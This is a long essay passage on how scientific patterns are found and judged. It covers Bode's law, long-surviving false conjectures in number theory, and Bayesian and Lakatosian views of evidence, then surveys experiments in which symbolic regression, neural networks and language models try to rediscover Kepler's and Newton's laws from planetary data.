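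These five cases support Patel's claim that discovery often comes before proof, although they are famous because the guesses were good. They give less support to the idea that discovery is mostly trial and error, because Archimedes and Euler each had an argument that produced the answer, and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had a reason for choosing the quantity they calculated. Gauss and Ramanujan come closest to the kind of search Patel had in mind, since each found a short rule in a long table. Tao told Patel that scientists now often collect a large set of data before looking for hypotheses in it, and mathematicians were working in that order by the 1790s. A computer could have found all three of Ramanujan's patterns by trying thousands of rules on MacMahon's table, but Archimedes had no table to search for the area of a parabola.

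## Patterns that turned out false, and how to weigh a pattern

A fair test of Patel's comparison needs patterns that fitted the evidence but were wrong, as well as the successful guesses of Archimedes, Euler and Gauss. Tao gave him one such pattern, Bode's law, and suggested that Kepler was lucky not to end up in Bode's position.

### Bode's law

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Daniel Titius added a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun to a book he was translating. Johann Bode repeated it in 1772, and it now usually carries his name. If the Earth's distance is 1, the rule is

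distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵐ

where m is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Going one step back from Venus, to m = −1, would put Mercury at 0.55, which is much too far out, so Titius dropped the second term for Mercury. He also had to leave a place empty between Mars and Jupiter.

| Body | Year of discovery | Bode's law | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | ancient | 0.4 | 0.39 |
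| Venus | ancient | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | ancient | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | ancient | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | ancient | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Kepler and Titius both had six planets, but Kepler had better evidence because Titius had far more to adjust. Titius's rule has three constants (0.4, 0.3 and 2), a gap and an exception for Mercury. That makes five choices to fit six distances, which leaves roughly one distance to test the rule.

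Kepler's third law has one adjustable number. If the units are the Earth's year and its distance from the Sun, a planet's period equals its distance raised to some power, and each of the other five planets gives a value for that power. On modern figures all five values lie between 1.499 and 1.501. Kepler's distances were a little less accurate, but they put all five within about 0.006 of 1.5. If we take 1.5 from the first planet, and the other four were equally likely to give any value between 1 and 2, the chance that all four would land within 0.006 of it is about one in fifty million. Even if Kepler had tried a thousand formulas of this kind, a lucky match would have been very unlikely. Tao was right that six points are few, but these six were enough for a formula this simple.

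Bode's law later passed two real tests, with the discoveries of Uranus and Ceres. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, looked for the reason by generating random solar systems. They placed nine planets at random between 0.2 and 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, discarded any system whose planets were too close together to be stable, and fitted a rule with three adjustable constants to the rest. When they required wider spacing between planets, the random systems fitted about as well as ours does. The zone that a planet keeps clear is roughly proportional to its distance from the Sun, so in a tightly packed system each planet is farther out than the last by about the same factor.

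Our solar system fit the rule unusually well only when Hayes and Tremaine skipped one place in the sequence and left out three planets. Its misfit was then 10 to 30 times smaller than the average for the random systems. They attributed this to astronomers having chosen those exceptions to fit our planets.

Later work on planets around other stars supports some regularity in their spacing. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020) compares real systems with 900 random ones and concludes that the spacings that fit the rule are not random. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) also finds that real systems fit much better than random ones, but notes that random systems fit better too when they are required to be realistic. So Tao's description of Bode's law as a "numerical fluke" is fair for the law's constants,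 but planets probably do tend towards regular spacing.

### Patterns that held for billions of cases

Mathematicians can test a pattern on far more than six cases, but some patterns have still failed after very long runs.

Gauss's estimate of the number of primes up to x, the logarithmic integral, is slightly too high in every count anyone has made. Granville and Martin, in *Prime Number Races*, list an excess of 38,262 at a trillion and 1,932,355,207 at 10²². According to *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* (2025), computations have confirmed the excess for every x up to 10¹⁹, and people long conjectured that the estimate is always too high. But in 1914 the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved that the true count overtakes the estimate infinitely many times.

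Riemann's formula helps explain the delay. It suggests that Gauss's estimate is too high by about √x/ln x on average, while the zeros of the zeta function push the true count up and down around that level. Littlewood showed that some of the upward pushes are at least a fixed multiple of (√x/ln x) × ln ln ln x. The triple logarithm grows very slowly, reaching only about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and 1.9 at 10³¹⁶, but it eventually exceeds any number, so some pushes must lift the true count above Gauss's estimate. The lowest crossing located so far is near 1.39 × 10³¹⁶, and mathematicians don't know whether it is the first.

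The choice of cases to check can also mislead. Granville and Martin print a table, at round numbers up to 100,000, in which the primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 always outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. They then admit that the table is misleading. The second group takes the lead at 26,861 and loses it by 26,863, so a table of round numbers does not show it. When primes are sorted by their remainder when divided by 3, the lead first changes at 608,981,813,029, as Carter Bays and Richard Hudson discovered in 1976.

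In 1919 George Pólya made a conjecture about how many prime factors whole numbers have, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Up to 10, five numbers have an odd count (2, 3, 5, 7, 8) and five have an even count (1, 4, 6, 9, 10, with 1 having none). Pólya conjectured that among the whole numbers up to any limit of 2 or more, those with an even count never outnumber those with an odd count. *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (Humphries, 2011) reports that the numerical evidence went up to 1,500.

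Albert Ingham gave a theoretical reason to doubt Pólya's conjecture. He showed that it would force the imaginary parts of the zeta function's zeros to satisfy linear equations with integer coefficients, and nobody had any reason to expect such equations. Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and Minoru Tanaka later found that it first fails at 906,150,257.

The third pattern is similar, but leaves out any number with a repeated prime factor, such as 12. Its running total adds 1 for each remaining number with an even count of prime factors and subtracts 1 for each with an odd count. The Dutch mathematician Thomas Stieltjes suggested in an 1885 letter that the total up to x always stays between −√x and √x, as *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) recounts. Franz Mertens published the conjecture, now named after him, in 1897.

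Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985. They showed that the Mertens function must sometimes exceed 1.06√x and sometimes fall below −1.009√x, but did not find where this happens. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, calculated the function for every x up to 10¹⁶. It stays within the conjectured limits throughout, and from x = 33 onwards its absolute value stays below 0.571√x. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, proved that the first failure comes before about e to the power 1.96 × 10¹⁹, a number with 8.5 billion billion digits.

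In all three cases the evidence is weaker than the number of checks suggests. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the total, and the pattern breaks only when enough waves peak together. The waves repeat at equal intervals of ln x, not of x. The lowest zero has a height of about 14.13, so its wave completes a cycle whenever ln x rises by 2π/14.13, or about 0.44. Checking every whole number up to 10¹⁶ takes ln x only to 36.8, which is enough for about 83 cycles.

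### How much should a successful test count?

Pólya published rules for this kind of judgement in *Patterns of Plausible Inference* (1954), four years before Haselgrove disproved his conjecture. The basic rule is that if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. The gain is large if B would have been surprising without A, and small if B was likely anyway. Confirming a new kind of consequence also adds more credibility than confirming another of a kind already tested. Euler's method became more credible by producing Leibniz's series for π/4 than it would have by matching another decimal place of the sum of the inverse squares. Pólya thought that everyone should agree on the direction of each change in belief, but that its size could vary between people.

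Under certain assumptions, Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which evidence should change the odds that a hypothesis is true. You multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

An astronomer before 1781 might have given Bode's law a 1 in 20 chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. The law fits the old planets to within about 5%, and we can assume that new planets will fit equally well if it is true. If it is false, we can assume that Uranus could be anywhere from Saturn's distance to four times that far, with equal ratios of distance equally likely. Uranus then has about a 1 in 14 chance of landing within 5% of the predicted distance, and Ceres, which could be anywhere between Mars and Jupiter, has about a 1 in 12 chance. The two successes multiply the odds by about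 14 × 12, or nearly 170, which raises them to about 9 to 1 in favour.

Neptune was 22% closer to the Sun than the law predicted. Suppose the astronomer allows a 1% chance that a true law would have such an exception. A miss was about 92% likely if the law was false, so the odds that the law is true fall by a factor of about 92, to 1 to 10, which cancels most of what the two successes added.

The result depends heavily on what "false" means. Statisticians have calculated likelihood ratios for Bode's law, and Hayes and Tremaine summarise three attempts:

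| Analysis | If Bode's law is false | Likelihood ratio for the law | Belief, starting from 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1969) | Planets scattered at random, on a scale of ratios | 300 to 700 | 94% to 97% |
| Efron (1971) | Gaps between planets grow with distance | 8 to 5 | 8% |
| Conway and Zelenka (1988) | Gaps between planets grow with distance | about 1 | 5% |

In testing Bode's law of planetary distances, Good left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto and guessed a penalty for doing so. Efron objected that this meant "fitting a three-parameter curve of uncertain form to ten points with three exceptions". Hayes and Tremaine criticise Efron's alternative too, because there is no physical reason for the gaps between planets to keep growing. Multiplying the probabilities is easier than choosing the assumptions behind them. Tao made the same point to Patel, saying that Bayesian probability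 can model how tests raise confidence in a conjecture but still depends a good deal on subjective starting assumptions.

Patterns seen only in small cases deserve particular suspicion. There are too few small numbers, so unrelated patterns often share them, which the British mathematician Richard Guy called the "strong law of small numbers". For example, if you put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest possible numbers of regions inside the circle for one to five points are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. For six points the answer is 31, not the 32 that doubling would give. A false rule has a good chance of passing the first few tests, so passing them should not raise your confidence much.

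### The random model of the primes

Number theorists also judge a conjecture by whether it fits a model that has worked elsewhere. One such model, the random model of the primes, uses Gauss's observation that a number near n has about a 1 in ln n chance of being prime, and treats the primes as if they were chosen at random with that probability.

For twin primes, the simplest version gives n and n + 2 a chance of 1/(ln n)² of both being prime. But the two are not independent. If n is odd, so is n + 2, so the chance that both are odd is 1/2 instead of the 1/4 that independence would give, and the estimate doubles. The chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is 1/3 instead of 4/9, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16 and for 7 it is 35/36. The factors for all the primes multiply to about 1.32. Summing 1.32/(ln n)² for n up to 100 million predicts 440,368 pairs, and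 the true number is 440,312.

In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the simplest version of the model gives the wrong number of primes in certain short intervals, and it doesn't predict the small, persistent leads in Granville and Martin's races. But Tao told Patel that when mathematicians have proved something about the primes, it has matched the model's predictions.

The model also distinguishes between two conjectures that the numerical evidence supported equally well. Mertens's total adds and subtracts 1 much like repeated coin flips. The running total of n coin flips is typically about √n in size, but as n grows it is certain to exceed any fixed multiple of √n at some point. It almost always grows more slowly than n to any power greater than one half, such as n to the 0.51. By this analogy, Mertens's conjecture should be false, but a looser version, in which the total grows more slowly than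 x to any power above one half, should be true. The looser version is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

### Trillions of zeros

Mathematicians have tested the Riemann hypothesis by checking whether the lowest nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the history of these checks. Riemann calculated the first few zeros, Jørgen Gram had 15 by 1903, and Alan Turing reached 1,104 on an early computer in 1950. Later teams checked 3.5 million in 1968 and 1.5 billion in 1986. Platt and Trudgian verified the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12* (2020).

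Calculating decimals can't show that a zero's real part is exactly 1/2, so Platt and Trudgian counted zeros instead. Along the line where the real part is 1/2, mathematicians can rescale the zeta function so that its values are real numbers, and the rescaled function must pass through zero whenever it changes sign. Platt and Trudgian counted these sign changes, then used a variant of a method of Turing's to confirm that they had found every zero up to that height, on or off the line. The calculation took 7.5 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core working for an hour) and kept strict limits on rounding errors. Platt and Trudgian could not confirm that earlier checks of similar size had done the same.

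Hurst's calculation tested Mertens's conjecture on about 800 times as many cases as Platt and Trudgian checked for the Riemann hypothesis. It found no counterexample, yet the conjecture is false. Checking trillions of zeros could not settle the Riemann hypothesis by itself, especially as some features of the zeta function vary with the logarithm of the logarithm of the height, which is only about 3.4 at the top of Platt and Trudgian's range.

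Mathematicians had other reasons for believing the Riemann hypothesis, and Pólya's rules give those reasons more weight. One was an analogy with elliptic curves. In the 1930s Helmut Hasse proved the corresponding statement for them, that the number of solutions modulo a prime p, counted as Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer later counted them, always lies within 2√p of p + 1. Another was the random model of the primes. Tao said that if the hypothesis were false, the primes would contain a pattern nobody knew about, and he expected people would quickly abandon cryptography based on primes. He still acknowledged in March that the consensus could be wrong. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof found with AI, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

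### Repairing a conjecture

A counterexample doesn't always end a conjecture. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied what happens next in *Proofs and Refutations*, a classroom dialogue published as articles in 1963–64. His main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces gives 4 instead of the 2 that Euler's formula predicts. A square picture frame can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Some of Lakatos's students say that these solids aren't really polyhedra and change the definition to exclude them, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Others limit the formula to a safe class, such as solids without dents or holes. This also keeps the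 formula correct, but it may exclude many solids for which the formula works.

The best response in the dialogue is to look at the proof. In a proof by the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy, you remove one face of the solid, stretch the rest flat as if it were rubber, and count the corners, edges and faces of the flat figure. The stretching step fails for the hollow cube and the picture frame. If you restrict the theorem to solids that can be stretched flat in this way, it still covers many solids with dents, and the restriction identifies the property that matters.

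Astronomers had no proof of Bode's law, so when they left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, they could only go by which planets didn't fit. They learned nothing from these exceptions about why the other planets fit. Mertens's conjecture was easier to repair, because Riemann's theory and the comparison with coin flips both suggested the looser version.

Lakatos describes how a few theorems developed, and a few cases can't show how often mathematics develops this way. He also rearranged the history to suit the dialogue and put the real sequence of events in footnotes.

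### Guesses that left no record

Histories of discovery rarely include the guesses that failed at the first check. We can't learn from Ramanujan's notes or Kepler's books how many patterns each man looked for and didn't find. The false conjectures of Pólya and Mertens are no more typical than the successes, since they are famous for having survived so long. Without a count of the ordinary failures, we can't work out from these stories what proportion of plausible patterns are true, or how much better Kepler did than someone guessing at random.

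Counting failures as well as successes can completely change how well a method appears to work. Tao told Patel that AI tools had helped to solve about fifty of the more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which looks impressive when people announce the solutions one at a time. In systematic trials that also recorded the failures, the success rate was perhaps 1% or 2% on any given problem. Nobody can run such a trial on the seventeenth century because, as Tao pointed out, we have one timeline of history, with perhaps a hundred stories of turning points. He said that a million alien civilisations, each making its discoveries in a different order, would give us a decent chance of learning which strategies work.

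## Experiments that give machines the planetary data

Since about 1980, researchers have run programs on planetary data to see what laws the programs find. Unlike the original discoveries, these experiments can be repeated, so researchers can count how often a program fails. Programs easily find Kepler's third law from a table of periods and distances. They have more trouble with ellipses and with the step from orbits to forces, and their successes often depend on how much of the answer the researchers supplied.

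### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits given data. In ordinary regression, a person picks the type of formula, such as a straight line, and the computer only finds the best constants. A symbolic regression program builds candidate formulas from variables, numbers and operations such as multiplication or sine. Many programs imitate evolution. They start with random formulas, keep the ones that fit best, alter them or swap parts between them, and repeat. A long enough formula can fit any data, so the programs also penalise length. Some return a list of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, for a person to choose from.

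The number of possible formulas grows so quickly with length that no program can try them all. Many would also fit the data equally well, as Duhem argued about force laws, so every program needs a built-in preference for some formulas over others, which computer scientists call an inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that if the data could have come from any function at all, no learning method does better on average than any other. A preference for short formulas helps only because many real laws are short. Researchers who already know the answer can easily choose preferences that lead to it.

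### The third law from a table

Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon wrote one of the earliest of these programs, BACON. As King (2026) explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, BACON used rules of thumb, such as looking for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. Two such rules are enough to reach the third law. If two quantities rise together, the program divides one by the other, and if one rises as the other falls, it multiplies them.

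| Planet | Distance a | Period T | a/T | a²/T | a³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.608 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.46 | 0.324 | 3.087 | 0.999 |

A planet's distance from the Sun, a, and its period, T, rise together, so we divide a by T. The ratio a/T falls as a rises, so we multiply the two and get a²/T. That rises as a/T falls, so we multiply a²/T by a/T and get a³/T², which is the same for every planet.

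King thinks BACON mattered less for the laws it rediscovered than for breaking part of scientific discovery into steps a machine could carry out. The steps support Patel's view that a machine could have found the third law, but they aren't the random trials he described, since each step depends on the result of the one before. They also need a column of distances from the Sun, which astronomers had only because of Copernicus.

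In *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection*, Hossain, Katzke and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer program, SYRAN, using the periods and average distances of 13 planets and dwarf planets. SYRAN searches for formulas whose value stays close to 1 for every normal case, so it can flag cases that break the pattern. Some formulas, such as sin²x + cos²x, always equal 1 and are therefore useless. To avoid them, SYRAN also tests each candidate on random numbers and penalises it if the result is still close to 1.

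SYRAN tried 30,000 candidates for each formula it produced. A typical run took about a minute, and about 30% of the formulas were versions of the third law. Hossain and colleagues compare this with the roughly ten years Kepler needed. The comparison is unfair to Kepler, who had to work out the distances himself and spent most of that time on other projects. Someone who didn't know the third law would also have had to pick it out from the other formulas. Hossain and colleagues present the example only as a check that SYRAN works, and they used it to choose settings for their later tests.

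### Mars and the Moon

In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark released AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program that rediscovered a hundred equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It relies on properties that physical formulas often have. For example, it uses a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers) to detect whether a problem splits into smaller ones with fewer variables.

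Zi-Yu Khoo and colleagues used AI Feynman in 2023 to recover the equation of Mars's orbit from Kepler's *Rudolphine Tables*, after building in some knowledge of astronomy. Kepler had calculated those tables from his own laws, so the ellipse was already in the data. Recovering it was much easier than finding it in Brahe's observations, as Kepler had done.

The same group then tried the Moon. The Moon moves faster when it is nearer the Earth, so it gets ahead of a body moving at a steady rate and then falls behind it. Let M be the angle that the steady body has covered since the Moon's nearest point, and v the angle that the Moon has covered. To a first approximation

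v − M = 2e sin M

where e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle, and is about 0.055 for the Moon. Shah, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman*, started from a year of hourly positions from NASA. They converted these to positions in the plane of the orbit, divided them into monthly cycles and ran the program three times.

| Input | Functions allowed | Formulas returned for v − M |
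|---|---|---|
| M | All | M/(M² + M + 1) − 0.2 and two others like it |
| M | Trigonometric | −arctan(0.2M) and −0.4M |
| sin M, sin 2M, sin 3M | Trigonometric | 0.1095 sin M and three others |

The formula 0.1095 sin M is correct and gives e = 0.0548. By that stage, though, the program only had to choose among three sines and find one number. Shah and colleagues had also used Kepler's first two laws to calculate v, so the curve they gave the program already obeyed those laws. The failures are more informative, because the program could not find a sine wave in carefully prepared data until it was given the sine as an input.

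Pablo Lemos and colleagues got further in 2023. They trained a neural network on 30 years of the motions of bodies in the solar system, then used symbolic regression to extract a formula from the network, and obtained Newton's law of gravitation. They had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, whereas Newton had to work those laws out himself before he derived the inverse-square law.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

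Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits, which Kepler could do, also learns Newton's mechanics. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with no physics built in.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained the network to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. It did this very well, even for solar systems outside its training data. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stayed still.

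Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further, a step called fine-tuning, to predict the strength of the force on a planet. A network that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should learn this quickly, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. They drew five random samples from the network's force predictions and used symbolic regression to find the formula that best fit each sample. In these formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance.

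| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| Newton | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the procedure itself was not at fault.

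The result counts against the network having one simple law, since all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. It doesn't show that the network contains five laws of gravity, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and here it was describing poor predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

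Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games nearly always predicted legal moves. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to find legal moves, which is what its training rewarded.

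The network may also have needed nothing beyond Kepler's laws to predict the planetary data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse, and a network that fitted ellipses would have had no errors left to correct. The data contained none of the departures from Kepler's laws that Duhem considered the best evidence for Newton's theory.

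The force test was also difficult because the force depends on a planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. The network therefore could not infer the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force readings from each test system in the fine-tuning. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and symbolic regression again gave a wrong law, m₁ × exp(−r).

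### Why the amount of history matters

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers. The network therefore had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues reconstructed positions from the trained lists, a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. A network needs more accurate positions than this to calculate a force that depends on distance.

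Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. In this version, small errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away, because the network uses each prediction as input for the next. Adding random errors to the past positions during training largely fixed this, and the network then predicted better than the versions that used bins.

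They next varied the context, which is the number of past positions the network can use. To find out what the network was calculating, they used probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a chosen quantity, such as the force, from the network's internal numbers. The table gives the R² of the best probe, where 1 means a perfect estimate.

| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
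|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions the network represented the force almost perfectly, as Newton would have done, but with 100 it represented the ellipse, as Kepler would have done.

The reason is that two positions are enough to predict the next one if you know the force. With no force, the planet would carry on in a straight line and cover the same distance again. Gravity moves it towards the Sun by the acceleration times the square of the time step, so

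next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

This is nearly exact for short steps. Suppose a planet moves round a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the Sun is 1/r², and the time step is 0.2. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it in by 0.04, to (0.9799, 0.1987), and its true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Newton's proof of the area law divides the motion in the same way, into a straight step and a pull towards the Sun.

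If the force is unknown, two positions don't determine the orbit, because many ellipses with the Sun at one focus pass through the same two points. Three exact points determine it. A network given 100 positions can therefore fit the ellipse and continue along it without calculating a force, and the extra points help average out errors.

The network with the long context also predicted more accurately, so anyone who chose the context by accuracy would have chosen 100 positions and got Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues chose two because they knew that in Newton's mechanics the next position depends on only the last two. They describe this as a general assumption that the future depends on the present state and not on a long history. A physicist could make that assumption without knowing the law of gravity, but the number two comes from Newton's mechanics. Kepler thought a planet moves only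 while something pushes it, so he might well have thought one position was enough.

Their setup was simpler than Vafa's in one important way. Every orbit had a Sun of the same mass, so the network had to capture how the force changes with distance but not how it depends on mass. The network never produced an equation. Liu and colleagues point out that a probe only works if a person already knows which quantity to look for.

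### Does a network that predicts orbits understand them?

Liu and colleagues think that to understand data, a system must both predict it and find the mechanism that produces it. They suspect that only a system that has found the mechanism would cope with situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses a less demanding definition, under which a system understands some property of the world if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing it models and supports reliable predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, from none in a system that has only memorised its training data to a lot in one that predicts correctly in a wide range of new cases. By this definition Vafa's network probably has some understanding of where planets go, since it could predict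 orbits in new solar systems, but very little of the forces on them. Its failed force predictions fit Freeborn's suggestion that neural networks often have a "fractured understanding", made up of pieces that work locally, don't match the natural variables of the subject and are poorly connected to each other.

Kepler would also have failed Vafa's test, because he was wrong about the force. A network that fails to produce Newton's law may therefore still match what Kepler achieved with orbits. Patel's comparison requires only that, because Patel expected somebody else to explain the patterns that AI found.

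Newton's force law was valuable because it worked for falling stones as well as planets. Vafa's test checks for this kind of transfer, which makes it more useful than asking whether a network understands orbits in general. The test also gives a definite answer that doesn't depend on how you define understanding.

### Language models and disguised data

Language models are trained on text about Kepler and Newton, so their answers may come from memory. Even so, three reasoning models from 2025 did badly on a small version of the force test. Vafa and colleagues told OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that a planet was orbiting the Sun and gave them 450 of its positions, with force readings for ten of them labelled only as "outcomes". The models had to fill in the other 440 readings. They could have calculated these from one reading and the inverse-square law,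 but most of their answers were poor.

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha disguised the data more thoroughly. He simulated 30 years of observations of a sun, a Mars-like planet and a pole star, as seen from an Earth-like planet. The roughly 15,000 observations were about ten times as precise as Brahe's. He removed the labels, told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment, and hinted that the underlying model was extremely simple and almost geometrical.

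ChatGPT first tried fitting circles with different centres. It then broke the data down into repeating cycles, adding more and more, much as Ptolemy's followers added circles to circles. Later it tried the sum of two circles, in which every point on one circle becomes the centre of the other. This is how Mars would look from the Earth if the Sun circled the Earth and Mars circled the Sun. It didn't try ellipses for the planets. After 67 minutes it described the data as "a rotating ray / breathing-orbit system". Panchekha then told it that the answer was the sum of two ellipses, seen through a spherical transformation. After another 41 minutes it largely agreed, which is much easier than finding the answer.

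Panchekha thought ChatGPT had come close to Kepler's key insight when it noticed a 2.1-year cycle, which he took to be the length of Mars's orbit. Mars takes about 1.9 years to orbit the Sun, and 2.1 years is the time between its oppositions. Astronomers had known about that cycle since antiquity, but Kepler's triangles depended on the orbital period.

ChatGPT had cleaner and more plentiful data than Kepler, but Kepler knew he was looking at planets. The history suggests that this context mattered, though Panchekha says it didn't matter much. Physical ideas guided Kepler's main choices, and nobody would look for a driving force in a nanocircuit. ChatGPT also had to discover that the numbers were angles on a sphere, which Panchekha admits may have made the task too hard.

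It was a single run with an older model. The post is undated but mentions GPT-5 as a current system, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with a model from late 2026. Better evidence about newer models comes from other kinds of data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 118 problems from six sciences for *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* To check how much the models remembered, they first gave them only a description of the variables, and Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 44% of the best published formulas.

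Huang and colleagues altered published formulas so that models could not answer from memory, then had the models experiment on simulations of the altered versions. A model scored 100% for recovering the whole altered formula and 50% for recovering only the published part. GPT-6 averaged 72%, Claude Opus 5.5 59% and GPT-5.5 58%. A newer model might therefore do better on Panchekha's data, but we can't know by how much without testing it.

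GPT-6's formulas fitted real data about as well as the best published ones, but a good fit didn't guarantee a sensible law. One model's best formula for a nuclear physics problem contained a peak that doesn't exist. Weaker models proposed formulas as good as those of the leading models, but were worse at choosing which to submit. This supports Tao's view that ideas are easy to generate but hard to choose between, and suggests that Patel's millions of AI Keplers would need better judgement as well as more attempts.

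### Working back from the third law

The programs that found the third law did not explain it. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) addresses explanation, the step Peirce would have called abduction. The system it describes starts with a law and a theory too incomplete to explain it, and looks for the missing assumption.

For the third law, Srivastava and colleagues used a theory of two bodies, with masses m₁ and m₂, that circle their common centre of mass at distances d₁ and d₂. Its five equations are the law of gravity, the formula for the force needed to keep a body moving in a circle, the equality of these two forces, the relation between the period and the rate of rotation, and the definition of the centre of mass. The researchers removed the law of gravity and gave the system the other four equations and the third law.

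The algebra is short enough to do by hand. In suitable units the force needed for the circle is m₂d₂/p², where p is the period. The third law gives p² = (d₁ + d₂)³/(G(m₁ + m₂)), where G is a constant. The centre of mass satisfies m₁d₁ = m₂d₂, which means that d₂(m₁ + m₂) = m₁(d₁ + d₂). Substituting both gives

force = Gm₁m₂/(d₁ + d₂)²

which is Newton's law of gravity. AI-Noether finds it without knowing which quantities the missing equation contains. It works out all the solutions that the known equations and the third law have in common, splits them into pieces that can't be divided further, and tests each equation that describes a piece. It keeps those that complete the explanation.

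The system recovered each of the five equations, including Newton's law of gravity, when that equation alone was missing, in about a tenth of a second on average. When Srivastava and colleagues removed two or three equations at once, it succeeded in 5 of 10 cases. It succeeded in all four cases where it still had the law of gravity, but in only one of the six where that law was missing.

For circular orbits, nearly everything except the equation for gravitational force was in place once Huygens had published his formula for acceleration in a circle. AI-Noether constructs the missing equation itself, so Frankfurt's objection to Peirce's pattern of abduction doesn't apply to it. But Srivastava and colleagues supplied all the quantities the system could use, including a symbol for the gravitational force. The system had to find an equation for that force, whereas Newton also had to conclude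 that the force on the Moon and the weight of a stone were the same thing.

### Who chose the variables

The other experiments gave machines a similar start. BACON and SYRAN received periods and distances, and AI Feynman succeeded with the Moon once it had sin M. The transformers received positions in the plane of the orbit, and Liu and colleagues put the Sun at the centre. Kepler had only directions, seen from a moving Earth, and most of his work on Mars was converting them into a path round the Sun. Only Panchekha's test included that problem, and ChatGPT got about as far as Copernicus had.

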